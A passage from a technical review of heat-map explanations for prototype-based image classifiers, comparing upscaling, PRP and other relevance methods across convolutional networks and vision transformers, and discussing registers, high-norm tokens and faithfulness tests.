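LRP users have to choose a rule for each type of layer. In one experiment, Binder and colleagues used the input-layer rule for the pixels, squared activations for the pooling layers, a rule with gradually changing settings for the convolutional layers, and the basic rule for the dense layers. PRP uses a different combination. With no agreed correct map to compare against, users may be tempted to choose the rules that give the cleanest picture, which favours the positive-only rule.

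Normalisation layers add another choice. In a ResNet, batch normalisation follows each convolution. Once training has finished, it multiplies each channel by a fixed factor and adds a constant. The software can pass relevance straight through this step or first merge the step with the convolution into a single layer. The two methods may produce different heat maps, even though the network's output is the same.

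For example, two inputs to a convolution might contribute 3 and −1, and the normalisation might multiply their sum by −1 and add 3, which gives 1. If the software passes relevance through the normalisation unchanged, the positive-only rule gives all of it to the first input. If the software merges the layers, the contributions become −3 and 1, so the first input gets nothing. A positive factor would not reverse the signs, though the added constant could still receive some of the relevance.

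LRP code also has to account for how the layers connect. Sixt and colleagues had to add support for a ResNet's skip connections to their software package, which did not support recurrent networks at the time. Mistakes are hard to spot because nobody knows what the correct heat map looks like. Sixt and colleagues found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code for guided backpropagation that kept the maps identical even when the early layers had random weights. Guided backpropagation still ignored the later layers after the bug was fixed, so the bug had exaggerated a real failure.

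Someone who controls the weights could also change a positive-only map without changing any prediction. Suppose a neuron's output of 2 comes entirely from the bird's beak. An attacker adds two copies of a unit that responds to the sky with a value of 5, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1. Their contributions cancel for every photograph, so the output is still 2. The positive-only rule leaves out the negative contribution and assigns 5/7 of the relevance, or 71%, to the sky. Under the basic rule, the relevance passed back through the two copies would also cancel.

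Heat maps from methods other than LRP can also be attacked. Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier papers that manipulated heat maps in unintended ways. Sixt and colleagues cite work in which slight changes to the network's architecture made Grad-CAM produce arbitrary explanations, so using an upscaled map does not protect against a dishonest developer.

### Fine detail from the photograph

A PRP map has a separate value for every pixel and often follows the outline of a beak or a letter. It looks more precise than an enlarged 7 × 7 grid, but some of that detail may come from the photograph's edges and not from anything the network learned.

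Adebayo and colleagues compared several kinds of heat maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The pictures looked strikingly similar. People tend to accept such outlines because they expect the evidence to be at an object's edges, but ImageNet classifiers often rely more on texture than on shape. Sixt and colleagues point out that a cat's outline filled with elephant skin can make a network choose the wrong class, while the modified backward passes still tend to highlight contours.

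On VGG-16, the later layers could make whole regions brighter or darker, but they hardly affected the pattern inside a region. In a positive-only map, the information specific to a prototype may therefore be about as coarse as an upscaled map, with the fine lines coming from the early layers' response to edges. Guided upscaling produces a similar mixture when it takes its edges from the colours of the photograph.

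In the horse photograph, PRP marks the letters of the watermark and leaves the grass around them mostly unmarked. The network may well have used the letters, but PRP may also mark them because they have much sharper edges than the grass. Redrawing the map with random weights in the backbone would help to separate these explanations. If the letters stood out just as clearly, their sharp outlines in the original map would not be evidence that the network had learned to use them.

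## Both methods in vision transformers

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional backbones, where a grid position can depend on distant pixels but usually responds most to nearby ones. A vision transformer can mix information from the whole photograph in its first block, which makes upscaling riskier. This mixing also complicates relevance propagation, whose basic rules assume sums with fixed weights.

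### Patches, tokens and attention

A vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 photograph into a grid of patches, usually 14 × 14 patches of 16 × 16 pixels each. A linear layer turns the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector called a token. The network then adds a position embedding, a vector that encodes the patch's place on the grid. Many models also have a class token, which starts with no image content and ends as a summary of the photograph. The 196 patch tokens at the output serve as the feature map.

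The network updates its tokens in a series of blocks. In each block, an attention step computes a query, a key and a value for every token, all of them vectors. To update token i, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token j, which gives a score z_ij after scaling. The softmax function converts the scores into weights:

weight of token j = exp(z_ij) / Σ_k exp(z_ik).

With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The update for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A small neural network then processes each token separately.

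The formula doesn't include distance, so a token in the top left corner could take two thirds of its first update from the bottom right corner. The architecture therefore does not guarantee spatial correspondence.

### What keeps a token in place

Skip connections help preserve the correspondence between tokens and patches. Each block adds its update to the token instead of replacing it, so the patch's own content stays in the sum unless later updates outweigh it. Position embeddings also help because they let the network learn to favour neighbouring patches, although they would also let it learn a constant displacement.

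Training makes a large difference to how well a token's position can be predicted from its output vector. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to predict a token's grid position from that vector. The classifier predicted the exact position of 28% of ordinary tokens for the small version of DINOv2, a model family trained on unlabelled pictures. For DeiT3-M, which was trained on labelled pictures, the figure was only 7.5%, even though the reported baselines imply that there were fewer possible positions (196, compared with 1,369 for DINOv2).

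Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute DINOv2's result to a training task in which the model predicts the content of hidden patches. This task favors tokens that retain local information, whereas training on a class label for the whole picture does not. The test is still only indirect evidence of spatial correspondence, because a token could retain its position but lose its patch's content.

### Background tokens that describe the whole picture

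Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found a clear case where this correspondence fails. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of the output tokens had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the others. These tokens mostly lay in uniform background areas, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours.

A linear classifier found the exact position of 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm tokens. A linear model also reconstructed a patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens. But high-norm tokens were much more useful for identifying the picture's subject. On the CUB bird photographs, a classifier named the species correctly in 18.6% of cases when given one random ordinary token and in 84.9% when given one high-norm token.

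Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image. A patch of empty sky can therefore match a bird prototype very well.

The replication by Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model but qualified the general account. High-norm tokens also occurred in several small models, although Darcet and colleagues had not seen them in small versions of DINOv2. In DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, these tokens were much worse than ordinary ones for reconstructing pixels, but the two groups hardly differed on the position test. In transformers that process the image at several resolutions or within local windows, high-norm tokens sometimes held more local information than ordinary tokens.

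### What a high-norm token does to an enlarged map

The effect depends on how the network compares a token with a prototype. Suppose a token on the bird's head has a norm of 40 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the prototype, while a background token has a norm of 400 and a cosine similarity of 0.2. If the prototype has a norm of 1, its dot product is 32 with the head token and 80 with the background token. The enlarged map would peak in the background, and after rescaling to between 0 and 1, the head would appear at 40% of full brightness.

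Cosine similarity does not depend on the norm, so the head would score 0.8 and the background 0.2. With ProtoPNet's distance formula, the long background vector would have almost zero similarity to a prototype of norm 40 because the two are so far apart, and this would leave a dark spot in the map.

Many transformers rescale their output tokens in a final normalisation layer. This reduces the differences in norm but does not restore the lost local content. If a background token still encodes the species, its rescaled vector can closely match a prototype of that species.

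A 14 × 14 grid would contain four or five high-norm tokens at the rate Darcet and colleagues measured. ProtoPNet marks the top 5% of pixels, which on this grid would cover about ten cells, so these tokens could account for almost half of the marked area. If two of them were far apart, the rectangle around that area could stretch across much of the photograph.

### Registers, and what they leave unsolved

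Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any patch. The network can store global information in them and discards them at the output. With registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. On one collection, a method that finds objects from the feature map improved from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

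Registers originally required retraining the model. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to add them to an already trained model. In OpenCLIP, they traced the high norms to a small set of neurons, with fewer than ten in the layer where the norms first rise. They could move the high-norm tokens anywhere in the picture, even into the shape of a heart, by copying these neurons' activations to other grid positions.

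Moving the high norms to an extra token outside the picture left OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off instead lowered accuracy by about 20%. The model therefore needed the stored information, but not at any particular place in the picture. This comes close to a real version of Carmichael and colleagues' thought experiment, in which rearranging the feature map doesn't change the prediction.

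Removing the high norms does not ensure that the map peaks in the right place, however. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, computed the cosine similarity between the class token and every patch token. The result is much like a prototype's similarity map, with the class token in place of the prototype. They then checked whether the highest value fell inside the box that people had drawn around the object:

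| Training | ResNet | Transformer | Transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Pictures with captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| Unlabelled pictures (DINO) | 71.1% | 45.3% | not reported |

For the ResNets, the average of the feature map took the place of a class token. The DINO transformer has no high-norm tokens, yet its map peaked outside the box in more than half the pictures.

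A peak outside the box could be faithful if the network used the background. To check this, Shi and colleagues covered the patches with the highest similarities in the photographs and classified the photographs again. Accuracy did not fall with more than half the patches covered and sometimes rose by about a point. Covering the patches with the lowest similarities caused a sharp drop. The high values therefore did not mark the pixels that the classification needed. The test measured the class prediction, though, and a prototype's similarity score might react differently.

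They attribute this to the combination of whole-image labels and unrestricted attention, which lets background tokens absorb information from the object. When they limited attention to small windows in every layer of a small transformer, the share of peaks inside the box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. PixPNet's smaller receptive fields had a similar trade-off. Their remedy instead changes which patch tokens contribute to the class token during training, and they report improvements on 12 benchmarks.

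*Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) also argues that high-norm tokens are a symptom of how tokens interact, and it replaces softmax with a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. *ElasticDino* (2026) distinguishes global information that leaks into patch tokens from artefacts caused by position embeddings. Registers address the leak, while another method, Denoising Vision Transformers, targets the position artefacts by requiring consistent features across different crops of a picture.

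### Why relevance propagation needs new rules

If a background token took most of its content from the bird, relevance propagation can in principle trace that content back to the bird's patches. But the basic rule divides relevance among inputs multiplied by fixed weights, and much of a transformer's computation does not have this form.

In an attention layer, the weights depend on the photograph. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, contributing 2 to the output. Gradient times input would assign 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, doubling the total. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes one solution, CP-LRP, which treats the weight as fixed and assigns all the relevance to the value. Patches that influenced the output only by changing the attention weights then get no relevance through this step.

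Softmax causes a different problem. It turns two scores of zero into two weights of 0.5, so inputs that the basic rule would ignore produce a nonzero output. Raising one score also lowers all the other weights.

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A token with the two entries 3 and 1 becomes 1 and −1, and so does a token with 5 and 1. The output doesn't respond to small changes in the entries, so gradient times input assigns no relevance to either one. A common fix is to treat the standard deviation as a constant. For the token with entries 3 and 1, the standard deviation is 1, so the first output is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1, and gradient times input assigns 1.5 to the first entry and −0.5 to the second.

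Every new type of layer might need another such rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) therefore proposes rules for elementary operations, such as addition and multiplication. Software can then combine these rules to build the backward pass for any layer.

### Chefer's method

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, published at a conference in 2021, combine relevance with gradients. Their method propagates a class score back through the network, with a correction that keeps the total constant across attention layers and skip connections. For each attention layer, it then computes a table with one entry for every pair of tokens:

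table = I + average over heads of max(0, G · R).

R is the relevance of each attention weight, and G is the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. The method multiplies G and R entry by entry and sets negative products to 0. An attention weight with relevance 0.3 and gradient 2 therefore gives 0.6, while one with the same relevance and gradient −2 gives 0. The identity matrix I represents the skip connection, through which each token keeps its own content. An attention layer usually has several heads, each with its own set of weights, and the formula averages over the heads.

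Multiplying the tables of all layers gives each patch token a number for how much it contributed to the class token. These 196 numbers form a 14 × 14 map, which bilinear interpolation enlarges to the size of the photograph. The network's weights therefore determine which patches matter, but all shading within a patch comes from upscaling. The method also treats each token in the product as a place in the image, although the tables record how the tokens mixed.

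Chefer and colleagues report a clear advantage over earlier methods on vision transformers and on text classification.

### AttnLRP and the missing positions

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, trace relevance through the whole network without combining it with attention maps. When two quantities that depend on the input multiply each other, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each. In the example above, the attention weight and the value would each get 1. For softmax, it uses the rule

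R(x_i) = x_i · (R(s_i) − s_i · Σ_j R(s_j)),

where x_i is a score and s_i is the resulting weight. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* derives the same formula from gradient times input. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets 0. The other 0.76 does not reach either score, so this step can lose much of the relevance.

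Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on language models and vision transformers and found it more faithful than the methods they compared it with. *Revisiting LRP*, by Chefer, Wolf and others, uses AttnLRP as its main baseline but points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers did not assign relevance to position embeddings. This omission violates conservation when the network adds these embeddings at the input.

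The proposed correction, PA-LRP, divides relevance between the patch and its position in proportion to their contributions. If the patch contributes 3 to an entry of a token and the position embedding contributes 1, and the entry's relevance is 8, the patch gets 6 and the position gets 2. The finished map adds up the positive relevance from both sources.

*Revisiting LRP* compares the two methods on three sizes of the DeiT transformer. One test covers the least relevant parts of each picture first, and a good map should keep accuracy high. The other covers the most relevant parts first, and accuracy should fall quickly. The table gives a summary of accuracy over the whole test, with relevance computed for the predicted class:

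| Model | Least relevant first: AttnLRP | Least relevant first: PA-LRP | Most relevant first: AttnLRP | Most relevant first: PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | 52.2 | 55.0 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| DeiT-Small | 50.7 | 53.5 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 43.8 | 50.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

PA-LRP was better at finding parts of the image the network didn't need. It was worse than AttnLRP at finding the most important parts in half the comparisons, counting those for both the predicted and the correct class. Its maps also overlapped more with outlines of the objects, but that is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness.

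Including relevance from position embeddings also changes what the heat map shows. DeiT adds the same position embedding to a given cell in every photograph. Relevance for this embedding can show that the network used the cell's location, but not that it used the pixels there. A map that sums position and pixel relevance conserves more of the score, but a viewer can't tell the two apart.

### Prototypes in transformers

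ProtoPFormer (2022) adapts ProtoPNet to transformers. Replacing only the backbone often produced prototypes that responded to the background. ProtoPFormer therefore adds a mask, computed from the attention weights, that keeps only tokens likely to lie on the object, and a training penalty that concentrates each prototype's matches in a small area. These changes move the bright areas of the enlarged map onto the bird, but they can't ensure that a token on the bird's wing contains only information from the wing.

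ProtoPFormer also compares some prototypes with the class token. This token has no position on the grid, so the comparison produces no similarity map to enlarge.

In ProtoViT (2024), a prototype consists of up to four smaller vectors, each matching a single token, and the matching tokens must lie close together. The explanation marks the corresponding patches with boxes, which avoids the blur of interpolation but still relies on each token describing its own patch. The ProtoViT paper tests this assumption with the attack that Sacha and colleagues designed, which changes only pixels outside the marked region, and reports results comparable to or better than those of convolutional prototype networks. This is encouraging for the backbones used, but it does not rule out that the background matters.

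Independent comparisons have been slower to cover vision transformers. Schlinge and colleagues left them out of their 2025 evaluation, partly because implementations of visualisation methods were lacking and partly because the tests with several labels per picture would have required complex changes.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each token as a combination of a few learned vectors, called features, chosen from a large set. Each feature has an activation at every token, so researchers can enlarge its activation map as they would a prototype's similarity map. They can also show the patches where the feature is most active, which relies on the same assumption about location.

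Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) chose the second option in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*. They trained separate autoencoders on register tokens and high-norm tokens from DINOv2, collected the nine patches that activated each feature most strongly, and had a vision-language model describe them. Features from registers seemed to represent objects and other high-level concepts, while features from high-norm tokens seemed to represent background and texture.

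The patches are a questionable guide to what registers or high-norm tokens encode. A register doesn't correspond to a location in the image, so a patch can only show where a similar pattern occurs in an ordinary token. A high-norm token does have a location, but the patch there may have little to do with the token's content. If such tokens store information about the whole image in areas of plain sky, the top patches will show sky whatever the tokens encode. The choice of model adds to the doubt, because Baxevanakis and colleagues found no high-norm outliers in the output of the small DINOv2 model. Varma and colleagues selected the top 2.37% of tokens by norm in an intermediate layer, which would select tokens even if none were outliers.

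They did test whether the features matter to the network. Removing the five most active register features lowered the similarity between the original and altered representations by 48%, but removing the five least active ones lowered it by 47%, so the effect depended little on which features they removed. These tests also changed the network's internal values, not the pixels, so they don't show whether the displayed patches caused the activations.

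### Enlarged maps in brain research

Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026) use enlarged prototype maps in *Prototypes of the Mind* to study which parts of a picture drive different areas of the human brain. They start with a 16 × 16 grid of tokens from DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2, and reduce it to 8 × 8. Four attention blocks process the result, and the model represents each of the 64 cells as a mixture of 128 of 1,000 prototypes. A linear layer then predicts the brain's responses, measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging, from a weighted average of the cells.

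For each brain area, they select the ten prototypes with the largest weights, combine their activations into one 8 × 8 map and enlarge it. The map for an area known to respond to faces highlights faces, and the map for an area that responds to bodies highlights bodies. They say the bright regions contribute most to the predicted response.

The combined map, as described, leaves out the weights the model gives the cells when it averages them. If two cells have activations of 0.4 and 0.2 and weights of 0.01 and 0.10, the first looks twice as bright but contributes 0.004 to the average, while the second contributes 0.02.

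The grid may also be shifted. In the added attention blocks, each cell can use information only from itself and earlier cells in reading order, so content can move right or down but not back. Training rewards the model for predicting the next cell's features, which could lead a cell to encode what lies to its right. A shift of one cell would be an eighth of the picture's width. The published maps show no obvious shift, but a small one would be hard to see because faces and bodies often cover several cells.

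Chen, Ahn and Tsao also altered the prototype activations and used an image generator to redraw the pictures. Removing face prototypes removed faces, and exchanging two blocks of 3 × 3 cells moved the faces. This shows that the activations contain usable information about location. The result doesn't rule out a constant shift, because the generator learned from the same maps and could have learned to correct for it. Covering parts of the original photograph and measuring the change in the predicted response would test the enlarged map more directly.

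## Tests of which heat map is more faithful

A heat map ranks the pixels of a photograph by importance, so changing the top pixels should affect the network's output more than changing the others. Researchers check this in two ways. A deletion test blanks out the pixels in order, starting with the most important, and records how fast a score falls. An insertion test starts from a picture without usable content, such as random noise, and restores the photograph's pixels in the same order. The score recovers quickly if the map is faithful.

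For prototype networks, the recorded score is usually the similarity score of one prototype, because the heat map is supposed to explain that score.

### Reading a deletion curve

Suppose a prototype has a similarity score of 6 and two heat maps rank the pixels of the same photograph differently. We blank out the top 0.5% of pixels under each ranking, then 1%, 1.5% and 2%, and run the network each time:

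| Pixels deleted | Score with map A | Share left | Score with map B | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 100% | 6.0 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 3.0 | 50% | 5.7 | 95% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 25% | 5.4 | 90% |
| 1.5% | 0.9 | 15% | 5.1 | 85% |
| 2% | 0.6 | 10% | 4.8 | 80% |

The area under the curve summarizes each column of shares in one number. If we join the points with straight lines, the average share left is about 36% for map A and 90% for map B, so map A is better at finding the pixels that matter. Xu-Darme and colleagues multiply the area by 10,000. When deletion stops at 2%, a map whose pixels have no effect scores 0.02 × 10,000 = 200, while map A would score about 73 and map B 180. In an insertion test, a larger area is better.

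### Adding pixels to noise

Gautam and colleagues compared PRP with upscaling in an insertion test on the traffic-sign network from their yellow-square experiment. For 50 clean pictures of stop signs, they ranked the pixels with each method and inserted them in that order into a random image, replacing its pixels. They then added the yellow square to the same 50 pictures and repeated the test. As a baseline, they inserted pixels in random order.

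PRP recovered the similarity score faster than upscaling, both with and without the square. PRP also did better when measured by the score for the class "stop sign".

The comparison is fairly narrow, since all 50 pictures belong to one class of a five-class problem, and the results are curves without a summary number. In the test, two of the ten prototypes scored highly on pure noise. An insertion test can hardly rank heat maps for these two, because their scores have little room to rise. The published average includes both.

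Carmichael and colleagues ran the same kind of test on PixPNet, their network with a limited receptive field, using 50 randomly chosen samples. They scaled the area under the curve by the difference between the photograph's score and the noise's score. A value near 1 means the score recovered almost immediately. Values slightly above 1 are possible because a partly restored picture can match a prototype better than the photograph does. They also recorded the share of pixels that had to be restored before the score reached its original value.

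The available PRP code supported only ResNets, so Carmichael and colleagues could include PRP for two of their ten backbones:

| Backbone | Heat map | Area under the curve | Pixels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, cut after the 2nd block | Receptive-field map | 0.98 | 4.1% |
| | PRP | 0.95 | 25.4% |
| | Upscaling | 0.88 | 96.8% |
| ResNet-50, cut after the 3rd block | Receptive-field map | 0.58 | 72.8% |
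| | Upscaling | 0.42 | 97.8% |
| | PRP | 0.34 | 100% |

PRP did better than upscaling on ResNet-18 but worse on ResNet-50, where the score returned to its original value only when every pixel had been restored. The ResNet-50 result matters more in practice because that network classified 76.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 57.2% for ResNet-18.

The receptive-field map had the largest area on all ten backbones. Some of this advantage comes from the method itself, because restoring every pixel in a cell's receptive field also restores the cell's original value, whatever noise remains elsewhere. Restoring the top pixels of a PRP map does not guarantee this. But on ResNet-18 the score recovered after 4.1% of the pixels were restored, although the mean receptive field covers 15.4% of the photograph, so the bell-curve shading inside each field probably helped too.

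### Deleting up to 2% of the photograph

Xu-Darme and colleagues used deletion, removing 0.1% of the image, or about 50 pixels, at each step. They stopped at 2% because heavily masked photographs are unlike the network's training images.

They tested two kinds of explanation, the picture of a prototype on its own training image and the picture of the matching region in a test photograph. For ProtoPNet, they took the ten regions of each test photograph that best matched prototypes of the predicted class. For ProtoTree, they took the regions where the network detected the prototype. They used each network's own upscaling method, which enlarges the whole similarity map for ProtoPNet and only the best-matching cell for ProtoTree.

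The first number in each pair is for the prototypes' own images and the second is for test photographs. Lower is better, and 200 means no effect:

| Network | Backbone | Photographs | Upscaling | PRP | SmoothGrad × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | VGG-19 | Cropped birds | 82 / 148 | 77 / 139 | 74 / 136 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | Cropped birds | 78 / 142 | 62 / 121 | 74 / 132 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | Cars | 91 / 176 | 61 / 136 | 68 / 141 |
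| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | Birds | 196 / 190 | 153 / 130 | 181 / 164 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | Cars | 192 / 181 | 150 / 142 | 175 / 168 |

Upscaling came last in every row, most clearly for ProtoTree on birds. Deleting the pixels that the upscaled maps ranked highest there lowered the similarity by an average of 2% on the prototypes' own images and 5% on test photographs. With PRP, the drops were about 24% and 35%.

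The differences were smaller for ProtoPNet on cropped birds. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that cropping makes heat maps more likely to cover the important pixels, because the bird fills more of the picture. With the VGG-19 backbone, SmoothGrad times input was slightly better than PRP, and upscaling was slightly worse than both.

The 16-pixel offset of upscaled ResNet maps, which VGG networks don't have, might explain part of this pattern. A 32 × 32 square shifted 16 pixels down and to the right covers only a quarter of its correct area, and 2% of the photograph is about the size of one such square. Moving the upscaled ResNet maps up and to the left by 16 pixels and repeating the test would show how much the offset matters.

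A random map gives these numbers some context. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, a shorter paper on the same experiments, report the average share of the similarity left and add a method that ranks pixels at random. These are some of their results with ResNet-50:

| Explanation | Random | Upscaling | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
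| ProtoTree, bird prototypes | 99% | 98% | 78% |
| ProtoTree, test photographs of birds | 98% | 95% | 65% |
| ProtoPNet, prototypes of cropped birds | 77% | 39% | 31% |
| ProtoPNet, test photographs of cropped birds | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| ProtoPNet, test photographs of cars | 94% | 88% | 68% |

ProtoTree's upscaled maps were barely better than chance in this test. ProtoPNet's were much better than chance on cropped birds, where they achieved most of PRP's improvement over the random map. On test photographs of cars, ProtoPNet's maps were close to the random map.

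Results varied widely around these averages. For ProtoPNet on cropped test photographs of birds, the standard deviation was 28 percentage points for both upscaling and PRP, while their averages differed by only 10 points. Upscaling may well have done better than PRP on many photographs.

### Why scores for different networks are hard to compare

These tables don't establish that PRP works better on ProtoPNet than on ProtoTree, because the two networks use different similarity formulas, and the same change in the features lowers the score far more in ProtoPNet. If deletion raises the squared distance d² between a prototype and its own image from 0 to 0.1, the score falls to 26% of its original value with ProtoPNet's formula and to 90% with ProtoTree's, exp(−d²).

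ProtoPNet's formula also helps explain why its prototypes get lower deletion scores than its test photographs, since similarity falls most steeply near a perfect match. If a region in a test photograph starts at a squared distance of 0.1 and deletion raises this to 0.2, about 75% of the region's similarity score remains.

Xu-Darme and colleagues extended deletion to 10% of the image. On the prototypes' own images, the similarity under PRP fell below a fifth of its original value after less than 2% of the pixels were deleted for ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, but only after around 7% for ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19. They interpret the slower drop as evidence of a larger effective receptive field. They also suggest that ProtoTree's prototypes, which all classes share, focus less on very small details.

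Both ideas are plausible, but a slow drop could also mean that PRP ranked the pixels badly. Xu-Darme and colleagues argue that the slow drop doesn't cast doubt on PRP's faithfulness, because the similarity does eventually fall. That eventual fall is weak evidence, since almost any ranking would lower the similarity once enough of the photograph was removed. The similarity formula could also explain ProtoTree's slower drop, but not VGG-19's, because both ProtoPNets use the same formula.

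### Shapley values

*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different way to divide a prototype's match among the pixels. Its method, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values from game theory. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the match from adding that pixel, across all possible orders of adding the pixels to a blank picture.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, A and B. The output is 0 for the blank picture, 2 with A alone, 1 with B alone and 6 with both. A raises the output by 2 if it is added first and by 5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. B raises it by 1 or 4, so its value is 2.5. The two values add up to 6 because each pixel gets half of the extra 3 that appears only when both are present.

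Wolf and colleagues call a method faithful if it satisfies a fixed set of requirements, all of which Shapley values satisfy. One requirement, completeness, is that the values assigned to the pixels add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the blank picture. Another is that a pixel with no influence gets a value of zero. Wolf and colleagues prove that ProtoPNet's upscaled maps violate both.

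The proof uses a convolutional network with two layers. In each layer's 3 × 3 window, the top left weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the network moves everything down and to the right. The top left pixel of a 3 × 3 picture then activates the bottom right cell of a 2 × 2 output. Upscaling marks the bottom right of the picture, which had no influence on that cell.

Another requirement on their list is that two models with identical outputs should get identical explanations. PRP can fail this requirement, because merging a network's normalisation and convolution layers can change its PRP map without changing its outputs.

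Exact Shapley values are impossible to compute for a photograph, because the number of pixel combinations grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Wolf and colleagues approximate them by treating the choice of which pixels are present as random and passing a mean and a variance through each layer. To make this work, they modify ProtoPNet by dropping its logarithm and limiting the entries of the feature vectors to between 0 and 1. One picture took about 90 minutes on a data-centre graphics card, whereas Gautam and colleagues timed a PRP pass at less than a second.

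The evaluation covers only the prototypes' own training images. Wolf and colleagues set the most important pixels to zero one after another and recorded how far the features moved from the prototype. The distance starts at zero and should rise quickly, which gives a strongly negative score:

| Photographs | Backbone | Upscaling | ProtoPFaith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNeXt-50 | −0.000446 | −3.72 |
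| Birds | ResNet-50 | −0.000223 | −2.85 |
| Dogs | ResNeXt-50 | −0.001767 | −1.85 |
| Chest X-rays | Plain convolutional network | −0.001360 | −8.82 |

ProtoPFaith did better by a factor of more than 1,000 in every case. The size of this factor depends heavily on the choice to measure distance rather than similarity. With ProtoPNet's usual formula, a squared distance of 0.0004 would give 83% of the maximum similarity score and a squared distance of 4 would give about 2%, so a 10,000-fold difference in squared distance becomes a difference of about 34-fold in similarity. ProtoPFaith would still do better on similarity, but by a smaller factor.

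Wolf and colleagues did not test PRP, so their results show that Shapley values outperform upscaling but not how they compare with relevance propagation. ProtoPFaith's maps also often spread over much of the picture, including the background. Wolf and colleagues accept that this makes the maps harder to interpret and see it as a drawback of showing what the network computed.

### Why the results clash

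The comparisons differ in almost every part of their design:

| Comparison | Network | Test | Explained pictures | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gautam and colleagues | ProtoPNet | Insertion into noise | Stop signs | Best match anywhere |
| Carmichael and colleagues | PixPNet | Insertion into noise | Birds | Best match anywhere |
| Xu-Darme and colleagues | ProtoPNet, ProtoTree | Deletion up to 2% | Prototypes' own images and test photographs | Match at the original cell |
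| Wolf and colleagues | Modified ProtoPNet | Deletion, pixel by pixel | Prototypes' own images | Smallest distance anywhere |

**Scattered or compact pixels.** The pixels PRP ranks as most important often follow edges, while those of an upscaled map form solid patches. Suppose the network's first layer looks at 3 × 3 windows. Deleting 100 scattered pixels changes 900 windows, but deleting a 10 × 10 block changes only 144. In an insertion test, restoring the block completes 64 windows, while restoring the scattered pixels completes none, since each is still surrounded by noise. Deletion therefore favors scattered maps and insertion favors compact ones, regardless of which pixels the network used.

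This fits PRP's success in the deletion test and its failure on ResNet-50 in the insertion test, but it doesn't explain why PRP did better in the other two insertion comparisons. The blur that Xu-Darme and colleagues applied to their PRP and SmoothGrad maps also joins isolated pixels into small clumps. PRP as Gautam and colleagues define it doesn't include this blur.

The depth of the backbone could explain why PRP did so much worse on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18. PRP's positive-only rule loses information about its starting point as it passes through more layers, and Carmichael and colleagues cut ResNet-18 after 9 convolutional layers on its main path and ResNet-50 after 40. But PRP also beat upscaling on a ProtoPNet with a complete ResNet-50, so depth can't be the only reason.

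PixPNet also differs from ProtoPNet in that it compares vectors by the angle between them, whereas PRP's channel rule uses squared differences. This mismatch could have hurt PRP, but PRP did well with ResNet-18, where the same mismatch applies.

The result of a deletion test can depend on whether it records the score at one cell or the highest score anywhere in the image. Suppose a bird's two wings match a prototype with scores of 6.0 and 5.8. PRP explains only the better match. If we delete that wing, the score at its original cell might fall to almost nothing, but the prototype's similarity score, which is the highest score at any cell, falls only to 5.8. Xu-Darme and colleagues record the score at the original cell, so PRP would look excellent in their test, although the same map would look nearly useless in a test that recorded the highest score.

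Both measurements are valid. The value at the original cell shows whether a map explains that particular match, and the best match anywhere shows whether the map covers everything that could keep the score high. ProtoPNet's whole-map picture comes closer to showing everything that could keep the score high, but the deletion test measured the value at the original cell.

Xu-Darme and colleagues drop the signs of the pixel values before ranking the pixels. If SmoothGrad assigns 3 to a beak and −4 to a leaf that weakens the match, the leaf ranks above the beak. Deleting the leaf could then raise the similarity, which counts against the map even though SmoothGrad had the sign right. PRP values for a similarity score are never negative, so dropping the signs can only affect SmoothGrad, and may account for some of PRP's lead over it.

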